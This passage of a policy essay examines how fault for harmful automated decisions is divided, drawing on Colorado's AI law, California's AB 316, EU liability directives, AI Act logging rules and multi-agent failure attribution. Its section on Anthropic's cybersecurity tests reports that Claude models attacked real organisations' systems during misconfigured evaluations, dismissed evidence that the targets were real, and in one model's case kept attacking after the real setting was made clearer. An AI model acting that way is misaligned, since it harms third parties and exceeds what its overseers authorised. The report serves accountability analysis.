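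The August draft would also help Petrov correct the record. If the lender had not obtained the data from her and had no supporting documents, her own statement that the data were wrong would be enough. The lender would then have to make the decision again with the correct data. Neither federal notice rule requires this.

A person can also ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision and must pass four tests:

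- They consider relevant primary evidence that is available.
- They have training in conducting the review.
- They do not default to the tool's output.
- They have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and principal factors.

Petrov's clerk would fail at least the first, third and fourth tests. But the lender could keep using him, because the tests apply only to reviews requested after a refusal. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth believe that few people appeal insurance denials. If few people request reviews here too, most decisions will still get only the clerk's 90-second check.

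The third test is also hard to enforce because reviewers' own accounts of how much they rely on a tool are unreliable, as the European hiring and lending experiment showed. In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed that the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor reports to the person who did. It also proposed barring automated tools from assisting the review. These requirements are easier to check, and barring automated tools would make the review more independent of the model.

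In one of the department's examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card because of her credit score. The reviewer confirms only that the tool worked as intended and that the score was below the cut-off. If the score was based on someone else's debt, this review would miss the error unless the customer had already found and disputed it.

### How Colorado divides the fault

The section on liability covers only claims under Colorado's own anti-discrimination laws, though summaries can make it sound broader. Haddad could not use it for her negligence claim, and Petrov could not use it for a claim about a false record. It also mentions only developers and deployers. Petrov's data supplier would probably be neither, because the law does not treat a database as a decision-making tool.

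Where the section applies, a court must decide how much of the fault belongs to each developer and deployer. Suppose a group of job applicants wins $1,000,000, and the court puts 60% of the fault on an insolvent developer and 40% on the employer. The applicants could collect $400,000 from the employer under several liability, or the full $1,000,000 under joint and several liability. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) states that the law rules out joint and several liability. The section's heading supports this, but its text leaves room for exceptions. It creates no joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", and it does not reduce a claimant's recovery where existing law would not. The applicants could therefore argue that older law still entitles them to the full amount from the employer. No court has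 yet interpreted this wording.

A developer is liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". If a developer sold a tool for checking identities and a landlord used it to predict who would pay rent, the developer would not be liable. This limit seems fair, since the developer had no reason to test for that use. Goodwin expects developers to define their intended uses more clearly in contracts. Developers may also define those uses more narrowly than they advertise them. This should not protect them, because the conditions are joined by "or", so a developer that advertised a use could still be liable for it even if its contract excluded it.

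The law voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. In the example, the developer could not use a contract to shift its 60% share to the employer. The law makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the tool in an unintended way. Insurance also remains legal, so developers may respond by asking customers to buy policies that cover them both. Courts would then have to decide whether this arrangement has the forbidden "effect" of an indemnity.

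Goodwin argues that companies that can't shift these costs may do the testing that legislators removed from the law. That is plausible for large developers, given the earlier arithmetic. It is less convincing for a small developer that expects a big loss in court to bankrupt it, because it would not pay most of the damages.

### Rules, enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on notices, records and reviews. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an employee. With so little money, the department will probably depend heavily on complaints from people who notice something missing from a letter.

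Colorado's rules were still in draft after a public hearing on October 26, 2026. The Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for adopting them. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules, while Crenshaw asked for at least another year before companies must comply. The department has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. That may be sensible at first, but most of the failures in these cases were careless, not intentional.

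The legal challenge so far concerns the 2024 law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026. The Justice Department supported xAI, arguing that the state violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting some discrimination in favour of diversity. On April 27 a federal court paused the law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), xAI had 28 days to renew its challenge after the state replaced the law or issued final rules. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, and xAI does not appear to have renewed the challenge. The same argument would be harder to make against the new law, because it no longer contains the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

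### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity would conflict with this rule in a California court.

The excuse would be most damaging under several liability. If a jury could assign 20% of the fault to the software itself, Haddad would lose $200,000, because software can't pay damages.

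AB 316 does not make anyone liable, however. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence or another legal claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person or company. A developer whose model learned something unexpected after its sale cannot argue that the model acted on its own, but can argue that no reasonable developer would have predicted the result. The two arguments are very similar, so Matthias's responsibility gap could reappear in court as a dispute about foreseeability. AB 316 would have changed little in most of the cases discussed so far, because the defendants blamed each other and not the machine. Colorado has a comparable rule that using an automated tool is no defence to an existing legal obligation.

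### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold or put into service after that date. It replaces a directive from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable if a defect in the software causes harm.

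The victim can claim from several businesses, including the maker of the product, the maker of a defective component, and anyone who later modifies the product substantially. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer is liable too. A shop or other distributor can become liable if it fails to identify one of these businesses within a month of the victim's request. All those responsible are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the victim's compensation.

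If Haddad had been in the EU and the insolvent developer's model had an importer, she could have claimed $1,000,000 from that importer. The directive would not make the hospital liable merely for using a defective tool, so she would need to bring that claim under national law. The records company's liability is less clear. Information is not a product, but a continuous data feed can count as a component if a product needs it to work.

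The directive also helps claimants who have difficulty proving what happened inside a complex system. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

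A further presumption applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Judges refused some of the most useful data to the plaintiffs suing Workday and UnitedHealth, who would benefit from rules like these.

However, the directive would not cover most of their losses. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or violations of privacy, so it excludes a wrongly refused loan, flat or job. It also excludes an unjustified arrest, unless the arrest causes one of the listed harms. Of the earlier cases, it is most likely to cover a patient whose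 health worsens because defective software ended her care.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The proposal applied to deployers as well as developers, and it could have covered discrimination and financial loss where national law allowed compensation for them.

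The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the member states and the European Parliament. Critics had argued that companies did not need another set of rules on top of the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. The critics were right that the product rules overlap with the proposal for physical injuries, but the two barely overlap for a rejected borrower or job applicant.

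Such people can still use the GDPR, which lets anyone harmed by a violation claim compensation for both financial loss and distress. If several companies are responsible for damage from the same data processing, each is liable for the full amount, and one that pays it can recover the others' shares from them. This could help Petrov more than the product rules if she could show that the supplier's matching method broke the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

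### Should the deployer pay first?

One alternative to dividing fault at the victim's expense is to make the deployer strictly liable. It would compensate the victim in full, without proof that it was careless, and could then recover the other contributors' shares from them. Haddad would receive $1,000,000 from the hospital, and the hospital would bear the risk that the developer could not pay its $600,000.

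One argument for making the deployer bear the risk of the developer's bankruptcy is that the deployer can help prevent the harm. It chooses the tool, sets the cut-off and decides how much time reviewers get. Bearing that risk would give it a reason to choose developers that have insurance and tested products. It can't repair a hidden flaw in the model, but it can demand test results before buying, which a patient or tenant cannot.

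A large hospital or bank can also usually pay damages. A landlord with four flats may not be able to, and compulsory insurance might cost so much that she gives up the tool. That could be a loss, since the Colorado child protection trial suggests that some tools help people.

Strict liability for the deployer alone can also give the developer too little reason to fix a flaw that does a little harm at each of many deployers. Suppose an error in a scoring model costs 1,000 people $500 each, spread evenly across 200 lenders. The total loss is $500,000, and the developer could prevent it for $100,000. But each lender owes only $2,500, which is too little to justify suing the developer, so the developer may never pay for the loss. The victims also need a direct claim against the developer, like the one Mobley is pursuing on the theory that Workday is the employers' legal agent.

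Strict liability also needs a clear definition of the wrong. Haddad's injury is obvious, but lenders properly refuse many people, so a refusal alone cannot trigger compensation. A workable rule could cover refusals based on a false record, since someone can usually check whose debt it was. It is much harder to judge whether a score of 588 was too harsh for a correct record, and to decide that, a court would probably still have to ask whether someone was at fault.

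The strongest reason to let the victim claim first from the deployer is that her case is easier to prove. She usually knows who refused her or treated her, but she may not know who built the model or supplied the data. If each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, every defendant has a reason to blame companies that are absent or insolvent, and the victim loses money whenever one succeeds. If the deployer must pay first, the dispute about percentages is between companies that have contracts with each other and can demand each other's records in advance.

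It therefore seems best to hold the deployer fully liable where the wrong is clear, give it a right, which no contract can remove, to recover from the developer and data supplier, and let victims sue a developer directly when its flaw affects many deployers. Colorado has adopted only parts of this. Its ban on indemnities protects the division of fault, but only in discrimination cases, and a victim may still go uncompensated for an insolvent company's share.

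Even a good rule for dividing liability depends on evidence. In *Benavides*, Tesla said it could not find important crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer. Without those data, the jury would have had much less reason to assign any of the fault to Tesla.

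## Records that let a harmful decision be traced

Many disputes in the earlier cases were about facts that someone could have written down at the time, such as what a doctor read before signing a denial. A good record of each decision would settle many of these disputes cheaply. But several organisations would each have to keep part of the record, and the EU has postponed the law that requires some of this record-keeping.

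### A record of one refusal

Suppose Ana Petrov's lender had to keep a one-page record of every refusal. With some invented details, hers might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Unpaid debt of $2,300, from the supplier's file of March 3, matched by name and city without comparing dates of birth | Supplier's head of matching |
| Model and output | Version 4.2, score of 588 | Developer's product manager |
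| Cut-off | 620, set the previous October | Lender's head of credit risk |
| What the reviewer saw | The score, the cut-off and the word "decline" | Lender's head of operations |
| Time spent | 90 seconds | Lender's head of operations |
| Authority to override | Could send the file back with a written reason | Lender's head of operations |
| Reason given | None | The clerk |
| Letter | "Serious delinquency", sent March 5 | Lender's head of correspondence |

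A full record would have a row like the top one for every input, and would give the owners' names as well as their jobs. An owner answers for what their team hands to the next team, including any warning that should go with it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It thinks they should instead be able to name the reviewer and show what decisions that person could make, what events should make them intervene, and how they would pass a problem upwards.

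The note on how the supplier matched the debt is easy to leave out. Without it, an investigator would learn where the debt came from but not that the match was weak. With the note, the lender could also have held back any refusal that depended on a debt matched by name alone.

The version number lets an investigator repeat the calculation. If the developer has kept version 4.2 and the lender has kept the inputs, the investigator can remove the debt, run the model again and get 655. If the developer has overwritten the old version, nobody can be sure what Petrov's score would have been without the debt.

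### Which disavowals it would settle

All five defences in Petrov's case were true, so the record would confirm them. It would also supply what each of them leaves out.

| Defence | What an investigator could add from the record |
|---|---|
| The supplier sells information and doesn't decide | It sent a debt without comparing dates of birth |
| The score was correct for the data | The same version gives 655 without the debt |
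| The risk department treats everyone alike | It let a score 32 points below the cut-off through without a closer look |
| The clerk followed the procedure | Nothing on his screen could have revealed the mistake |
| The correspondence team only reports decisions | It had only a code to work from |

The clerk gains most from this because the lender's own record proves that he could not have known.

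In some cases, it was unclear whether a denial was true. WinnResidential told a human rights commission that it didn't know the facts behind Mikhail Arroyo's criminal record. A log of who had opened the full record would have shown whether this was true. In Fargo, a field for the source of the lead would have contained "facial recognition" instead of "intelligence information".

A record would have helped much less with CoreLogic's defence that the landlord made the decision. The judges knew who had chosen the settings and who had refused Arroyo, and had to decide the legal consequences of those facts.

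### Provenance and reviewability

Computer scientists call the history of a piece of data its provenance. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording the flows of data that lead to a decision, as well as the decision's effects. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) lists possible contents of such a record, including how a system processed the data, whom the data came from and went to, and how the system was configured at the time. With this record, an investigator can trace the data backwards to explain Petrov's refusal and forwards to identify everyone else who received the record of the false debt.

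Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, extend record-keeping from data to people. They borrow from English administrative law, in which judges review a public body's decision as a process that begins well before the decision and continues through its effects. They propose "reviewability", in which organisations keep records from a system's commissioning through its design, training and use to any later investigation, so that an outsider can review the whole process.

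Cobbe and colleagues mainly argue that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or the assumptions people make around it. Much research nevertheless concentrates on explaining models. Even a perfect explanation of how the model produced Petrov's 588 would leave out the fact that the clerk reviewed forty files an hour. Cobbe and colleagues also object to making people learn how models work to defend themselves, especially when those people have little choice about being subject to them. The records are mainly for the organisations involved and those who oversee them.

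They identify a problem they call unwitting opacity, in which nobody hides anything but nobody thinks to record the relevant facts about the organisation, such as what the clerk's screen displayed. They also warn that an incomplete record can mislead investigators. If the lender logged only the clerk's name and the time of his approval, he would be the only person an investigator could connect to the refusal, and the record could help to create a moral crumple zone.

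A complete record is harder to keep when the chain crosses several companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh, in their work on algorithmic supply chains, call the limit of what each company can see the "accountability horizon". *Position is Power* (2025) applies the term to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a language model. Each company can add its own, and these can change the model's behaviour considerably, but no company can see what the others have written. A lender that built its screening tool on such a model could log all its own instructions and still not know why the tool refused someone.

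Each company could keep its own part of the record under a shared reference number. The supplier would attach a number to the file it sold, the developer would store that number with the score, and the lender would store both with the refusal. No company would need routine access to another's systems. A regulator or court could ask each company for its entry under a particular number. This would fail if any company had deleted its part, so they would all have to keep their records for the same length of time.

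### Corrections have to travel as far as the mistake

Once companies know who received a signal, the law can and should require anyone who corrects a record, score or alert to tell everyone who received the original. Those recipients should have to tell anyone they passed it to. Such a rule might have prevented the police response to the cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School.

Suppose the supplier had sold Petrov's file to three lenders and to a tenant-screening company that had used it in reports to five landlords. Nine organisations would have the false debt on record. If the supplier corrected only its own database, none of them would find out. If it also told its direct customers, the lenders and the screening company would know, but the landlords would hear about it only if the screening company passed the correction on.

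Existing law sometimes requires organisations to tell earlier recipients when they correct or delete personal data. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person who gets an item deleted can have the agency notify earlier recipients of the report, but she must name them, and they must have received it within the past six months, or two years if they obtained it for employment purposes. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell each recipient without being asked, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The GDPR rule is better for Petrov because she may not know who bought her file.

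Neither rule makes a recipient reconsider decisions it has already made, so a lender could delete the debt from its records and leave the refusal in place. Colorado's August draft would require the lender to decide again, which is easy if it has kept the inputs and can rerun the model.

Notifying recipients of a correction also takes time. A lender can process a correction the next day with little harm, but police may reach a school within minutes of an alert. It would be safer if recipients of urgent alerts had to check that the alert was still active before acting, because a correction may arrive too late.

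### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep parts of such a record for high-risk systems, including most credit scoring. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and let deployers monitor how the system works.

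The Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to identify a stranger. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A credit-scoring system could apparently comply without logging who reviewed a refusal, what that person saw or how long they took.

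The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The last requirement may achieve little by itself, since warning the European professionals about a biased model made no detectable difference to how closely they followed it.

For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can exempt the police where it considers this rule disproportionate, so whether the rule applied in a case like Angela Lipps's would depend on that exemption. If two officers compared the same two faces, their checks would still have the same weakness as the Fargo detective's.

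The duties of deployers are the closest to Petrov's record. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support,
- make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control them,
- monitor the system and report serious incidents,
- tell people that they are using a high-risk system to make decisions about them, and
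- keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Petrov's lender would struggle to show that its clerk had the necessary support. The lender could argue that the supplier controlled the data about her debt and that the developer controlled some of the logs. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the result. They must also document each use in the case file, so a detective who opens the file should at least learn that a name came from software.

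The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. Carmen Arroyo waited almost eight months to find out why WinnResidential had refused her son, and by then a deployer following that minimum could have deleted them. Banks keep their logs under financial rules, which may require them to be kept longer. The four-year period in Earnest's settlement seems more realistic for someone who has to discover a mistake, complain and perhaps sue.

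### The postponed dates

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The date moved mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

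Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Developers and public authorities must make systems intended for those authorities comply by August 2, 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. This gives developers a reason to release a system by November 2027 and then avoid improving it.

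It is less clear whether the right to an explanation applies yet. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, which sets out the right, is in a chapter that the EU did not postpone, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that no system yet qualifies. An applicant could answer that the Act already lists high-risk uses and that the EU would have expressly postponed the right if it had meant to.

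BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants these explanations to include the specific data used about a person. Such an explanation would have shown Petrov the debt straight away. A lender can only provide that data if it has kept it, so the right to an explanation is much less useful while the logging duties remain on hold.

### Finding the decisive error among AI agents

Some companies now give a task to several AI agents, which pass work to each other much as the organisations in Petrov's case did. When such a system fails, its developers want to know which agent's mistake caused the failure. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. They look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

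Suppose a lender uses five agents to check an applicant's income. She earns $3,400 a month and needs at least $3,000 to get the loan, but the agents refuse her.

| Step | Agent | What it did | Would correcting this step alone have got her the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Misspelled her street in its instructions | No |
| 2 | Searcher | Fetched statements from two years ago | Yes |
| 3 | Calculator | Correctly worked out an income of $2,100 from them | No mistake to correct |
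| 4 | Checker | Saw a letter from her employer giving $3,400 and ignored it | Yes |
| 5 | Writer | Sent a refusal that matched the result | No mistake to correct |

The planner made the earliest mistake, but it had no effect. Correcting either the searcher's mistake or the checker's would have got the applicant the loan. The searcher acted before the checker, so the searcher's mistake at step 2 is the decisive error.

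This definition is useful for repairing a system because it helps developers find where the trouble began, but it is a poor way to divide blame. The checker existed to catch mistakes like the searcher's, and under Chockler and Halpern's measure both would have a responsibility of 1. The definition can also fail to identify anyone. If the lender's records also wrongly listed her as bankrupt, and that alone was enough to refuse her, correcting any single step would not prevent the refusal.

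Research usually starts from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that it contains logs of 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-designed system. Experts labelled each log in several rounds until they agreed. Zhang and colleagues tried giving a language model the whole log at once, having it judge one step at a time, and having it repeatedly halve the section of the log to search. The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time.

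The newer methods focus more on how steps depend on one another. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* turns the log into a graph of causes, *DeFA* (2026) follows dependencies between steps, and *BLADE* (2026) audits how agents use information. This is close to what research on decision provenance recommends for organisations. A reader who knows that step 3 relied on the statements from step 2 can work backwards from the false income instead of reading every entry.

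Much of the progress in 2026 has been in building tests where the mistake that caused each failure is known. Experts reading a log can only infer which mistake mattered. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, which starts with a successful run, inserts an error and keeps the run only if it then fails. It has 12,326 failed runs, each caused by a known inserted error. The *BLADE* tests remove any information that would reveal where the error was, and do not give the methods being tested the correct answer to the task.

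But most real failures are more complicated than a single mistake in an otherwise successful run. Petrov's case involved a weak match, a rigid cut-off and a reviewer who saw almost nothing. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this with 289 expert-labelled runs and allows for more than one reasonable view of what went wrong. Even in Who&When Pro, some runs have several acceptable answers, according to *DeFA*. A company that used such a tool after an incident should treat its answer as a starting point, especially if the answer would clear the company.

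### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by an outside partner, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet.

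Anthropic described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September, it instead judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

It still assigned part of the fault to the setup. The partner's environments were misconfigured, and none of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

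It faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and for recklessness, because they continued the task even when this could cause harm.

Researchers got part of the evidence by rerunning the models from points in the original logs after changing what the models could see. This is close to the test for a decisive error, and the results differed between models. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack when researchers made it clearer that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Better instructions might therefore have prevented much of what Opus 4.7 did, but probably less of what Mythos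 5 did.

A separate incident supports this conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection cannot explain that case.

The misconfiguration would count as the decisive error in the four incidents, because it came before anything the models did and correcting it would have prevented the harm. An investigation should also examine the models' behavior. Anthropic argues in its assessment that its models should behave well even when other protections fail, much as a bank expects its guards to stop a thief who finds a door unlocked.

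Anthropic trained the models, so as developer it is responsible for any fault in them. Calling a model misaligned doesn't make the model answerable for the harm. Anthropic was also responsible for running the tests, so it shares responsibility for the setup with its partner. Because Anthropic has an interest in how its conduct appears, the independent investigation it has agreed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could be more informative than its own account. METR will have access to logs and to employees, who may share confidential information.

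The case also suggests caution about the "reason given" in a record. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what they had written. The European hiring and lending experiment suggested that a human reviewer's stated reason deserves similar caution. Better evidence comes from what was on the reviewer's screen and how similar reviewers decide without the recommendation.

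Anthropic had kept its logs but first searched only about 141,000 of them and missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million logs and had Claude review 9.2 million of those. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act, might never have found the January incident.

### Lawsuits, secrets and paperwork

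Companies may reasonably fear that detailed records will help people sue them. Workday has used attorney-client privilege to withhold its bias tests. Companies would find it harder to withhold records they make for every decision, because the privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, not ordinary business records.

Records also benefit companies that behave well. If UnitedHealth's doctors do judge each case for themselves, records of what they read would be the company's best defence. The companies with the most to hide would keep the fewest records if they had a choice, so record-keeping has to be compulsory, as it partly is under Colorado's new law. If a company can't produce a record that the law required, courts should also be able to assume the record would have counted against it.

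Trade secrets are a weaker objection to a record like Petrov's, which contains a version number, a score and a cut-off, but no formula or source code. The cut-off could be commercially sensitive, and applicants who knew it might try to manipulate their scores. Companies can address this by letting different people see different parts of the record. Petrov needs to see the data about her, and a regulator or court could decide what else she may have, as under the EU ruling on trade secrets. *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended AI Act, similarly makes some duties to share information between companies subject to the protection of trade secrets.

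Privacy may be a better reason to limit what is recorded. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything would raise surveillance concerns, and that too much information can hide what matters. A record of what the clerk saw is useful, but a permanent video of him at his desk would be excessive.

Keeping records also takes time. If Petrov's clerk had to spend another 30 seconds on each file typing a reason, he would review 30 files an hour instead of 40. Unless the lender hired more staff, he would probably take the 30 seconds from the review itself. Software can fill in almost everything else, and the lender could ask for a written reason in only one file in ten, chosen at random after the clerk had decided. That would add an average of three seconds per file, so he could still review almost 39 an hour.

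Measuring people also changes how they work. *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines how keeping records for oversight reshapes the organisations that keep them. If the lender began to criticise reviews shorter than two minutes, the clerk might leave each file open while he did something else. A very short time on a file is therefore better evidence than a long one.

### Naming someone who can answer

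The most serious objection is that even a perfect record shows what happened but not who should be held responsible. Petrov's record would provide good evidence on three of the four criteria in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, namely contribution, knowledge and control. To judge the fourth, the supplier's capacity to prevent the mistake, a court would also have to know how much comparing dates of birth would have cost and decide whether that expense was reasonable.

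Naming an owner in advance helps because the organisations must partly settle who is responsible before anyone has a reason to avoid blame. But the owner can become another moral crumple zone if, for example, the lender names a junior analyst as the owner of the cut-off when only the head of credit risk can change it. The record should therefore name the person with the authority to change that step. A regulator could check this by asking for an example of a change that person has made.
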